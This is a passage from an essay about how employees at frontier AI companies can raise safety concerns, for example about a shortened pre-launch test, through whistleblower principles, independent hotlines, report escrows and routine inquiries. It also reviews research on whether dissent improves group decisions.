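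The signatories argued that while governments had no effective oversight of AI companies, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. Confidentiality agreements stood in the way, and ordinary whistleblower protection focused on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with shares and other benefits that people have already earned.
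2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with those bodies or the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

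Under the fourth, staff should be free to go public until an adequate anonymous process exists, and should use that process first once it does. So the signatories were not claiming that the evaluator may call a journalist whenever she loses an argument. But they didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed, and a company and a worried employee will probably disagree.

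Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He also thought it would destroy trust, because companies had let staff discuss the risk of catastrophe in public on the understanding that they kept company secrets. Product teams, he argued, would stop inviting people who might block a launch or criticise it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that teams had invited her into launch discussions knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience addresses the worry about objections inside the company, but not the one about leaks.

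Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave the best argument for some protection for employees who speak out. The public can't tell whether a company is keeping its safety promises, and staff who see it break one may have nobody to tell except the company. Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, partly because employees couldn't trust any promise not to retaliate. He preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences. That would deter frivolous leaks, but also justified ones by people who couldn't bear the consequences.

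OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline, question sessions with the board and a safety committee led by board members, according to Computer Weekly's article *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. Employees can use these to raise concerns with people inside the company or on its board, but the signatories had also asked for a way to raise them with an independent organisation.

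### Speaking publicly about the race

Some safety researchers at frontier companies privately believe that the race to build superhuman AI is reckless and that an international ban would be better. In 2025, people worried about AI debated whether these researchers should say so publicly while keeping their jobs, a milder step that would not require revealing secrets.

Supporters of a public statement compared the situation to nuclear disarmament, in which a country can keep its weapons while making clear that it would join a treaty to reduce them. Nobody will start negotiating if everyone assumes the others prefer to race. Politicians may take safety researchers' silence as a sign that experts have things under control. Supporters also thought a statement would protect researchers from slowly adopting their employer's views and show that they had joined for the reasons they gave. They wanted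 companies to promise not to retaliate.

Safety researchers at the companies raised several objections. Famous scientists had already given the same warning, so a few more names might change little, and a ban might be politically hopeless anyway. Senior managers might come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. A memo or a discussion on internal channels could change colleagues' minds with fewer drawbacks. Others feared losing credibility by raising the alarm too early, and wanted to save public support for a pause until the evidence of danger was stronger. Some who kept quiet didn't want a ban.

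One sceptic doubted that even 50 employees would call for everyone, including their own company, to stop. Far more than 50 signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development, though it asked for less. The fear of punishment is hard to assess. One Anthropic employee reported little social penalty for criticising the race internally, while a former OpenAI employee remembered being afraid to speak even when he couldn't name anything specific he feared.

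The supporters have a stronger argument about honesty, since a researcher who thinks the race is reckless but sounds cheerful about it on podcasts misleads people. Their case for being deeply suspicious of researchers who stay silent is weaker. If a community praises alarm and distrusts silence, some people will exaggerate their alarm, and outsiders will learn less from what anyone in the community says. A public statement about the race also does little to help the evaluator, who wants someone to finish a test.

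### Employees have interests too

The strongest argument against pushing back is that its supporters suspect only leaders of being swayed by money, even though staff own shares too. After Anthropic went public, its roughly 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion of its shares, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each, although the shares are surely spread very unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had already cashed out $14 billion by June, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). In August, OpenAI bought back another $7 billion of shares from its employees at a valuation of $852 billion (Rahmoune, 2026, *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés*).

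This wealth gives staff a reason to stay quiet, so it casts more doubt on their silence than on their objections. Someone who opposes a launch that would make her richer is more credible because she is arguing against her own interest. But the pressure to stay quiet depends partly on how much someone has already sold. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and some 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, according to the Chinese business site 36氪, in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Only people who had held their shares for two years could take part. A veteran who has sold millions can afford to lose her job, while a recent recruit may still be counting on the next launch to make her rich. Shares can also distort objections, since someone who owns part of the leading company could profit from rules that slow down its rivals.

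Selection affects safety staff too. A company may attract optimists, as Kovarik and leogao describe, but its safety team may attract the people who are most alarmed. In the earlier example, where the true risk is 10%, a team of people who put it above 15% would average 17.5%, while the optimists would average 2.5%. Both groups would be sincere but wrong. Safety researchers may also have friends who admire them for sounding the alarm, and careers that depend on the danger being real. Widespread agreement among staff doesn't remove such biases, and it can partly reflect social pressure. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the November 2023 letter calling on its board to resign, but Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused, later described pressure to sign.

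So opposing leadership doesn't prove independence, and the chief executive has no more reason to accept the evaluator's general sense of danger than to accept his reassurance. But she can check the missing 200 attempts by asking someone with no stake in the launch to read the test plan and the logs. Those records will look the same to an optimist and a pessimist, whatever shares they own.

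## The case for an independent body that pools concerns

The evaluator and her nine colleagues each have a piece of the evidence about the shortened test, such as the pattern in the logs or the manager's remark about the schedule. Each piece could have an innocent explanation, but anyone who saw them all would want to examine the test closely before the launch.

Several people and organisations have tried to give safety-minded employees someone independent to turn to. In MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a hotline for AI staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit in Berlin, finds independent experts to answer employees' questions, and another nonprofit, Psst, matches reports from people who have noticed similar things. "A Right to Warn" had already called for an independent organisation that could receive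 concerns, and aviation has long had a confidential reporting system. Sharing evidence is also the first remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest for the unilateralist's curse.

### What ten people know together

Suppose that before anyone reports a concern, there is a 5% chance the test is flawed enough to mislead leadership. Each of the ten staff independently reports a concern with probability 0.3 if the test is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound, since people sometimes worry about nothing. Four report and six stay silent.

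- The odds of a flaw start at 5 to 95, or about 0.053.
- A report is three times as likely if the test is flawed (0.3 / 0.1), so four reports multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.
- A silence is a little less likely if the test is flawed (0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78), so six silences multiply the odds by about 0.22.
- The new odds are 0.053 × 81 × 0.22, or about 0.94, which is a chance of about 49%.

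If one person reports a concern and nine stay silent, the chance that the test is flawed is about 1.6%, which is lower than before anyone spoke. The chance falls because ten people would produce, on average, one report about a sound test and three about a flawed one.

Now suppose the four take their concerns to four different managers, and each manager knows nothing about the other nine employees. Each manager has heard one report, which raises their estimate of the chance of a flaw to about 14%. They might not think that is worth delaying a launch for, and none of them has enough information to reach 49%.

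At 49%, the test is still slightly more likely to be sound than flawed. That justifies running the missing 200 attempts, but not accusing the manager of anything. The figure also depends heavily on the probability that a person will worry about a sound test. If that probability were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same four reports would raise the chance of a flaw to only about 11%. An overseer would have to follow up its cases for years to learn such probabilities.

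A real overseer would read the reports as well as count them. The plan shows how many attempts the team intended to make, the logs show how far each one got, and the remark about the schedule suggests why the manager stopped. Once someone has put these together, it matters much less whether three people or five complained.

### Fear and rumour

The calculation assumes that worried people report their concerns. If fear instead stops nine in ten of those who would have reported, the probability of a report falls to 0.03 for a flawed test and 0.01 for a sound one. A report still triples the odds that the test is flawed, but silence barely lowers them (it multiplies them by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98).

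| Reports from ten staff | Chance of a flaw if people speak freely | Chance of a flaw if fear silences nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 2 | 6% | 29% |
| 3 | 20% | 55% |
| 4 | 49% | 79% |

A single complaint is mildly reassuring at a company where people speak freely, but a warning at one where they don't. An overseer can't interpret the complaint without knowing which kind of company it came from. Reports could be even harder to interpret because managers have more reason to intimidate staff when there is something to hide. If they do so only when a test is flawed, the absence of complaints suggests a flawed test.

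The other assumption is that people report independently. Suppose the colleague who heard the manager talk about the schedule told three others, and all four reported it. The overseer has four reports but only one observation, so the odds triple once instead of four times. Together with the six silences, that gives a chance of about 3.4%, far below the 49% the overseer would get by counting the four reports as independent. So the overseer needs to ask each person what they saw and what they heard from somebody else. It can't do that with an anonymous note unless it has some way to reply.

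### A hotline and a second opinion

A hotline is the simplest way to reach someone independent. An employee calls, describes the problem and hears whether it sounds serious. A hotline can also pool concerns if its staff record the company and model involved in each call, so that they give a fourth call about the same launch more weight than the first. Without those records, they may give every caller good advice and still not notice that several called about the same launch.

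Staff seem to want advice. About half of the employees AIWI surveyed at frontier AI companies doubted that they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with AIWI co-founder Karl Koch. None was confident that regulators would understand a concern or act on it effectively. That result is striking, even though people who distrust the existing channels may have been more likely to answer the survey.

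AIWI's answer is a free service called Third Opinion, which it announced in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), when it was called OAISIS. AIWI's *Third Opinion* explains the process with the example of Tom, who works at the fictional Omega AI Labs. Tom notices that the company doesn't publish its model test results, and he isn't sure whether he is overreacting. He asks through an anonymous web form whether a lab should publish them. The team helps him refine the question to ask when a lab should publish and what other leading labs have done. It then sends the question to three researchers, two of whom Tom suggested, and collects their answers over three weeks. Tom shares nothing confidential and decides for himself what to do next.

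*Launching Third Opinion*, the founders' announcement, argues that companies benefit too, because an employee who can't get advice may leak an issue just to find out whether it matters. The founders also hope to avoid "boy who cried wolf" situations. The evaluator could ask when it is acceptable to stop a planned test a third of the way through, and an expert could explain what 100 failures do and don't rule out. If the expert had a good answer, the evaluator could stop worrying without having accused anyone.

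But Third Opinion gives advice to one person at a time. It asks people to frame their questions so that nobody can identify the company, so if four of the ten wrote in, the team might not realise they were all asking about the same launch. It also deletes each conversation after 21 days of inactivity. These precautions protect the people who ask, but they remove the records needed to pool concerns.

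### Holding reports until they match

Pooling only works if somebody is willing to report first. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a way to make that easier, using sexual harassment at universities as their main example. An information escrow is a third party that holds a report in confidence and passes it on only under set conditions. A student could deposit a complaint about a professor, to be forwarded only if somebody else complains about the same person. She can do this without knowing whether anyone else has complained, because her complaint won't be forwarded alone.

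An escrow also reduces the influence of rumour. When an accusation becomes public, later accusers may copy it or reinterpret their own memories to fit it. People who deposit reports separately can't see what others have written, so two matching accounts are stronger evidence, provided the two people haven't talked.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who harass between one and four students. In their main example, one victim in ten would complain directly. When they add an escrow, 5% of the victims who would have complained directly use it instead, as do 15% of those who would have stayed silent. The chance that a harasser faces an investigation rises from 27.3% to 31.2%. The gain is modest, partly because about 74% of the complaints placed in escrow are never matched. If 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduces the chance of an investigation, from 94.6% to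 93.8%, because some of them use the escrow instead. Ayres and Unkovic got their inputs by informally asking professors and students, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size. An escrow helps where few people complain openly and several people know about the problem.

The evaluator's case seems suited to an escrow, since ten people know something about one test. But somebody has to choose how many reports will open it. Suppose, as before, that each of the ten has a 0.3 probability of depositing a report if the test is flawed and 0.1 if it is sound. If two reports are enough, the escrow opens for 85% of flawed tests and 26% of sound ones. Because only 5% of tests are flawed, about six in seven openings would be false alarms. If four reports are required, the escrow opens for only 1.3% of sound tests but misses about two-thirds of flawed ones. Requiring two is better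 if opening the escrow only leads somebody to check the logs, and requiring four is better if it leads to a public accusation.

A harassment report can also stay in escrow for years until a second victim comes forward, but the evaluator has a week. Ayres and Unkovic would let people complain directly even after depositing a report, and she would probably need to.

Psst runs an escrow for people in technology companies and government. The whistleblower lawyer Jennifer Gibson co-founded it in 2024, and its online "safe" opened in January 2025. TIME reported that users select their employer and the subject of their concern from menus. They can speak to a lawyer immediately or ask Psst's lawyers to act only if someone else raises a similar concern. If both people agree, Psst puts them in touch.

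Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, and 55 employees used a test version of the safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Gibson reported at least one match but said most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. This is a small record for a new service, and it doesn't yet show that matching leads people to speak up who would otherwise have stayed quiet.

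Researchers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab have worked with Psst on some of the technical problems. In *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp describes a prototype that encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on separate servers. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports arrive about the same company and subject, so even Psst can't read a report early. Another prototype checks that users work where they say they do, because outsiders could otherwise fill the escrow with made-up reports. The employee emails a randomly generated grocery list from a work account to a personal one. The mail server's digital signature proves that the work account is real, and the employer sees only the grocery list.

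But matching by category would miss the connection if one of the evaluator's colleagues filed a shortened test under "security" and another filed the same test under "management pressure". Broader categories would fix this, but they could also combine complaints that have little to do with each other. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) gives a reason to avoid that. In its model, witnesses risk retaliation, and a court severely punishes anyone who probably committed at least one offence. Potential offenders adapt, so that a person who has witnessed one offence has less reason to expect that somebody else has witnessed another. Reports become uninformative and offences frequent, whereas reports are highly informative and offences are rare when the court judges each accusation separately.

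An overseer that added up complaints about a manager over many launches might run into this problem, because the manager could cut one corner at a time and whoever noticed would expect no support from anyone else. Pooling ten people's observations of one test is different, because they all concern the same question. In the same model, a milder punishment can make witnesses' reports more informative, which is another reason to ask for the missing attempts before asking for the manager's dismissal.

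### Investigating without exposing anyone

An overseer that opens an inquiry only when somebody reports can expose the evaluator even if it keeps every report secret, because the manager can infer from the inquiry that somebody talked. Two colleagues helped to run the attempts, so the manager would have few people to suspect.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies this problem in a model with three players: an overseer, someone who may misbehave (here, the manager), and an employee who sees whether they do. The manager can threaten to punish the employee if an inquiry takes place. If inquiries only follow reports, the employee stays quiet, so no inquiry takes place and the manager never has to carry out the threat. The overseer hears no complaints and can't tell whether the manager is behaving well or the employee is afraid to report.

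The solution is to open some inquiries when nobody has reported anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the overseer investigates 60% of launches that someone has reported and 20% of the others. An inquiry is then only three times as likely after a report as without one. A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that somebody had reported should raise that to 25% after learning of an inquiry. If inquiries only followed reports, the manager would be certain. Carrying out a threat to punish staff after any inquiry would also do the manager more harm, because it would mean punishing staff who had kept quiet in a fifth of the launches that nobody reported.

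An earlier version of the paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2014), gives a rule of thumb. The overseer should first bring the two rates close enough together that people are willing to complain, and then raise both in proportion, for instance from 10% and 30% to 30% and 90%. The paper also argues that a promise of anonymity offers little protection when only a few people could have known, as with two police officers on patrol.

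Ignoring four reports in ten is hard to justify when the danger is a catastrophe. But frontier companies launch few enough models that an overseer could probably compare the test plan with the logs for every launch. Nobody could then tell from an inquiry whether anyone had complained, and the evaluator's report would only help the overseer decide where to look.

An experiment with garment workers in Bangladesh supports the idea that people say more when they can deny having said it. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) asked workers about harassment by phone for *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*. One version of the survey automatically recorded a random share of the answers as complaints, so any worker with a complaint on record could say the software had put it there. Reporting of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% to about 6% of workers; reporting of sexual harassment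 rose by 271%, from 1.8% to about 7%; and reporting of threats rose by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%. The sample of 2,245 workers (J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*) is large enough for counts like these.

The same trick would do little to protect the evaluator. Random answers can hide a "yes" but not a detailed account of a test that only a few people worked on. Routine inquiries would protect her better.

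### Five tests of an overseer

Whether she should trust a particular overseer depends on how it is set up. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Who appoints and removes it? If the chief executive can dismiss the overseer, it has a reason to avoid the findings that the chief executive would most dislike.
2. Who pays it? A body that lives on company money may fear losing it. One that lives on donations from people worried about AI may be too ready to find a problem.
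3. What can it see? Some overseers see only what employees bring them, while others can ask for the test plan and the logs.
4. Does it understand the technology? A lawyer can establish that the plan called for 300 attempts. Judging whether the later attempts came dangerously close to success takes someone who has run such tests.
5. What can it compel, publish or stop? At one extreme an overseer can only give advice, and at the other it can hold up a launch.

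Third Opinion and Psst have the advantage of independence, since AI companies don't choose who runs them, but they can't demand a company's logs or delay a launch. A company's own channel is usually better placed to do both, but less independent. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI welcomed a bigger role for OpenAI's compliance team but couldn't tell how independent the team was of the lawyers, the personnel department and the executives. It also found no way for an employee who disagreed with the outcome to appeal.

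Doing well on all five is hard. The company holds the logs, so an overseer usually needs either a law or the company's consent to see them, and the company can withdraw its consent.

How much power an overseer needs also depends on the dispute. If the dispute is about facts, the overseer may need only access and expertise, because leadership could change its mind once somebody competent has read the logs. If staff complain that the company broke a rule, the overseer can compare the decision with the rule, but it may need the power to publish its finding if the company ignores it. Pooling helps least with disputes about acceptable risk. If all ten staff think that a 3% success rate is too high, the overseer has learned only ten people's opinions, and it has no more right than the chief executive to settle the matter for the public. A nonprofit overseer would have to get that right from someone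 else, such as a legislature.

### Leaks, delay, capture and false reassurance

An overseer that collected reports from several AI companies would hold details of their security weaknesses and the identities of worried staff, which rivals, criminals and foreign governments would all want. Third Opinion limits the damage by refusing confidential information, but its founders admit that a court could force them to hand over conversations they haven't yet deleted. Psst does accept sensitive material. When its safe opened, a lawyer had access to the decryption key, and TIME pointed out that an opponent could sue to get the contents. An overseer could reduce these risks by collecting less. To pursue the evaluator's complaint, it could begin with how many attempts the team planned and how many it ran, which would be of little use to an attacker. It could read the logs at the company's offices and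 leave them there.

Delay is a more immediate problem for her. Third Opinion says answers can take several weeks, although it tries to go faster when time is short. An escrow may never receive a matching report. Unless the overseer can delay the launch, it may reach its conclusions after the model is released. She would do well to send leadership a memo in the meantime, since reporting to an overseer doesn't stop her from using ordinary channels.

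An overseer may also come to share the interests of one side. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, used to work there or would like to. A body that excludes them all will struggle to pass the fourth test, but one that draws mainly on people already alarmed about AI will have a different bias. Third Opinion requires its experts to be independent of the questioner's employer, which guards against the first bias but not the second, and it lets the questioner suggest whom to ask. Tom might well suggest researchers who he expects will agree with him. An overseer that also put each question to an expert it chose itself would be harder for a questioner to steer.

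False reassurance is dangerous because nobody may notice it. An expert who sees only a general question might tell the evaluator that companies often stop tests early, without learning that the later attempts were getting further. The evaluator would then drop a concern she should have pursued. Her colleagues might keep quiet because they assume someone else has already gone to the overseer. The company could then announce that it has an independent channel and that nobody has complained about the launch. If ten people feel free to speak and none of them reports a problem, the estimated chance of a flaw falls from 5% to 0.4%, but if most of them are afraid, it falls only to about 4%. An overseer could make such announcements less misleading by publishing how many reports it receives, how many launches it examines without having received a report, and which documents the company refuses to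 show it.

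## Does dissent improve group decisions?

A meeting is a simpler way to bring scattered evidence together than an overseer. The evaluator and her nine colleagues could meet with the people who will decide on the launch and tell them what they saw. Psychologists have run experiments on such meetings since the 1980s, partly to find out whether groups decide better when somebody disagrees. In the laboratory they often do, but working teams with more disagreement tend to perform slightly worse. The reasons for this difference matter to anyone wondering whether to object.

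### Choosing a pilot

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven strengths and three weaknesses, while the others each had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each student received a sheet with only six of the ten facts about each candidate. On every sheet, C had three strengths and three weaknesses, and the others each had four strengths and two weaknesses. All three students saw the same four strengths for each of the other candidates, but each student saw a different two of that candidate's six weaknesses.

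Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The best option shows only when the members of a group combine what each of them alone knows.

The students studied their sheets, wrote down which candidate they preferred and gave the sheets back. The experimenters then formed groups according to those preferences. For comparison, other groups received all the information from the start.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
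|---|---|---|
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagree, and nobody prefers the right one | 46 | 26% |
| They disagree, and one prefers the right one | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone has full information | 19 | 100% |

Unsurprisingly, groups did better when a member already preferred C. But disagreement also helped when every member was wrong, mostly because it gave them something to talk about. Unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54% of the information they had been given, while groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes and mentioned 71%. One unanimous group exchanged no information beyond its members' preferences. Groups that disagreed were also less inclined to keep repeating facts that everyone knew or that suited the speaker's own choice. As they discussed more of the evidence, they said more about C, and this statistically accounted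 for their better results.

The 26% is barely better than chance, since a group choosing at random among four candidates would pick the best one 25% of the time. Mistaken dissent seems to have stopped groups from being reliably misled, without making them good at the task. Only two of the 28 unanimous groups found the right answer, and if one more had done so, the difference between the two kinds of group would no longer have been statistically significant.

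The evidence that groups benefit from a dissenter who is right looks stronger. These dissenters had no more information than anyone else and couldn't prove their case alone, yet they usually persuaded their groups. But the experimenters couldn't randomly assign students to prefer C, so the students who did may have been a little smarter than the rest.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Garold Stasser and William Titus, who invented the task in 1985, found that 24% of groups solved it when the information favoured the same wrong option for everyone, and only 12% when it was meant to split them into two equal camps. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that few of those groups actually split as intended, and that two equal camps may behave differently from a majority facing one dissenter. In a 2002 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and the same four colleagues, only 5% of groups with a lone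 dissenter succeeded, compared with 0% of unanimous groups.

The evaluator's company also has a hidden profile. Everybody in the launch meeting knows that no attack succeeded, but the reasons to doubt the test are scattered among her and her colleagues. The experiment suggests that if they all arrive in favour of launching, they may never mention those reasons. But the students had advantages that she lacks. They knew from their instructions that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them knew something the others didn't, and they could win a music voucher for choosing correctly. They also had to agree unanimously, so nobody could overrule the dissenter.

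### What groups leave out

Groups generally handle scattered information badly. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined the results of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more of what only one member knew performed better, with a correlation of 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. General openness, such as keeping each other up to date, was less strongly correlated with performance (0.32).

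These figures partly reflect how researchers measured performance. For all kinds of sharing together, the correlation between sharing and performance was 0.51 when somebody rated the team's work, but a much weaker 0.21 when researchers used an objective measure, such as profit or a score in a simulation.

Teams also shared information least when they had most to gain from it. They spent far more of their discussions on what everyone already knew than on what only some members knew. They shared more when members resembled each other, and also when several members could have found the answer alone. A launch meeting of security engineers, lawyers and product managers has the opposite make-up. They are all invited because they know different things, but that difference also makes them less likely to share what only they know.

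Groups that talked more tended to share less unique information, according to Jarrett's (2009) summary of the research, *How to improve group decision making*. Some structure seems to help. Sharing unique information was more closely related to performance in structured discussions (0.46) than in free-form ones (0.34), and groups shared more when they were told to go through all the information before deciding or were given a format that made everyone contribute. Working virtually may help too. According to *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams*, which covers 94 studies, virtual teams share more unique information than teams that meet in person, though they communicate less openly overall.

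At the evaluator's company, this would mean asking each person to write down, before the meeting, what they know about the test that others may not. This takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to disagree.

### Can someone play the dissenter?

If disagreement helps, a company could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against every launch. Nobody would have to risk a career, since objecting would be part of the job.

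Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in which participants discussed how much compensation somebody should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and believed she was reading other participants' views, but the experimenters had written them all in advance. In one condition, everybody agreed with her. In the other two, one person argued for a high sum, supposedly either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were word for word the same, so any difference in results between these two conditions had to come from what the participant believed about the person making them.

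In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) summarise earlier work in which people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for what they already believed. They then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one who openly disagreed with the assigned position and one who openly agreed with it. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. So dissenters are somewhat less effective when they have been assigned to argue a position, even if they believe it.

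Nemeth's explanation is that you can't really argue with somebody who is pretending (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Behavioral Scientist). A role-player won't be persuaded and has nothing at stake, so you have less reason to examine your own view.

But having a devil's advocate seems better than having none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review, cited in De Dreu and Weingart's *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003), found that people exposed to one made better judgements than people who weren't. The format may also matter. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, which sets two opposing plans against each other, in 25 groups given a complicated planning task. The groups with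 a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions than the others but took longer to produce a plan.

An appointed critic can also lack the evidence behind a real objection, which these experiments don't capture. A critic who hasn't read the logs can question the manager's summary but doesn't know that the later attempts got further. A company with no objectors could reasonably appoint a critic, but if an evaluator has a real objection, the company would do better to invite her.

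### Disagreement in working teams

Research on real teams is much less encouraging. It usually measures conflict with questionnaires and separates task conflict (disagreement about the work) from relationship conflict (personal friction). In the 1990s many researchers came to think that task conflict was good for teams and only relationship conflict was bad, and textbooks repeated this view.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) reviewed 30 studies and found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse performance, to about the same degree. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) covered 116 studies of 8,880 groups and did not find a strong negative relationship between task conflict and performance. The newest and largest meta-analysis, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun), covers 268 samples, and its result for task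 conflict falls between those of the earlier two.

| Meta-analysis | Studies or samples | Task conflict and performance | Relationship conflict and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | 30 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| de Wit and colleagues | 116 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 268 | −0.09 | −0.28 |

A correlation of −0.09 means that task conflict accounts for less than 1% of the differences in performance between teams. The correlation also varies widely around this average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in the middle 80% of settings. If these correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in almost two out of five settings.

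*The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a news item from Yuan's business school, UIC Business, claims that all forms of conflict "undermine team outcomes", but the studies mostly found a correlation, which doesn't establish a cause. Even so, the meta-analysis found no significant positive relationship between task conflict and any type of performance, including innovation and decision quality. Conflicts over who should do what (−0.33) and over status (−0.38, from only 15 samples) were more negatively associated with performance than personal friction was.

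Top managers don't seem to benefit either. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined 78 articles on firms whose top managers held different views about strategy. They expected that different views would either give managers more information to work with or set them against each other, and the evidence favoured the second. Managers who differed got on worse and were worse at exchanging and combining information, which students did better when they disagreed about pilots.

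### Why the laboratory and the office differ

One reason is that teams in trouble have more to disagree about. Suppose there are 100 teams, 50 with sound projects and 50 with troubled ones. People object in 10 of the sound projects and 30 of the troubled ones. All the sound projects succeed, whether or not anyone objects. Objections save 6 of the 30 troubled projects in which people raise them, and the other 44 troubled projects fail.

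- Of the 40 teams with objections, 16 succeed (10 sound and 6 rescued), or 40%.
- Of the 60 teams without objections, 40 succeed, or 67%.

Objections did no harm here and saved six projects, but a researcher who compared the two groups of teams would find that disagreement was correlated with failure. De Dreu and Weingart thought something like this was probably happening in their data, because poor results make people rethink their plans and blame each other. Yuan and colleagues also found weak evidence of it. The relationship between task conflict and performance was more negative when researchers measured both at the same time than when they measured performance later. It was also more negative when team members rated their own performance, possibly because people who are fed up with their team rate everything about it badly.

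Disagreement about work can also turn personal. In De Dreu and Weingart's data, task conflict correlated with performance at −0.10 where it was weakly correlated with relationship conflict, and at −0.35 where the two were strongly correlated. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern. Students who meet once to choose an imaginary pilot have less reason to take disagreement personally, because they have no old grudges and won't compete for a promotion next year. Anger can also make people think less well. De Dreu and Weingart describe a 1998 experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst in which people who expected a hostile negotiation became less flexible and creative in their thinking, while people who expected a cooperative one did not.

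Whether dissent helps may also depend on what people disagree about. A hidden profile has a right answer that the group can find by combining its members' facts. Strategic questions often have no such answer, and two managers who want different things for the company can share every fact they have and still want different things. The same difference separates disputes about facts from disputes about acceptable risk. If the evaluator and the chief executive disagree about whether the model can break into the network, their situation is similar to the students'. If they agree that it might but disagree about whether to launch anyway, they are closer to Samba's managers, and there is much less reason to expect that arguing will improve the decision.

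The questionnaires do not make this distinction clearly. The most common one measures how often people in the group disagree about the work, so a team that argues about the meaning of a test result can get the same score as a team that argues about its budget. A newer questionnaire measures specific behaviour such as debates and discussions, and correlations were about 0.29 more favourable in studies that used it.

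Laboratory studies also define success as finding the best candidate, whereas field studies usually measure it by supervisor or team ratings of effectiveness, or by financial results. A safety team that persuaded its company to delay a dangerous launch might score badly on all the field measures, because they don't count the harm it prevented to people outside the company. So the field studies are better evidence that disagreement is unpleasant and harmful for a team than that it makes launches less safe.

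The experiments suggest that disagreement helps when it brings out facts, but the field studies suggest that much of the disagreement at work doesn't do this. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that disagreement is good in itself.

### When dissent helps

Dissent helps when the people who disagree take part in the decision. In *Minority Dissent and Team Innovation* (2001), Carsten De Dreu and Michael West studied two sets of working teams and found that those with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only when members participated a lot in the team's decisions. The study measured innovation rather than safety, and new ideas are easier to welcome than reasons to stop. But safety objections are probably wasted too when the people who raise them have no say in the decision. At OpenAI and Anthropic, where executives decide, safety staff have only a partial role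 as advisers.

Dissenters also need some acceptance from their group. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* (Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor, 2017) followed 92 groups of students who worked together for a semester at a Dutch university. At the end, each group drew a map of how the ideas in the course fitted together, and the researchers scored its complexity. Groups with more minority dissent drew more complex maps if their members felt accepted by the group. Where acceptance was low, dissent made no detectable difference. A complex map isn't necessarily a correct one, and acceptance wasn't randomly assigned, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Dissent and acceptance also tended not to occur together, so the useful combination is fairly rare.

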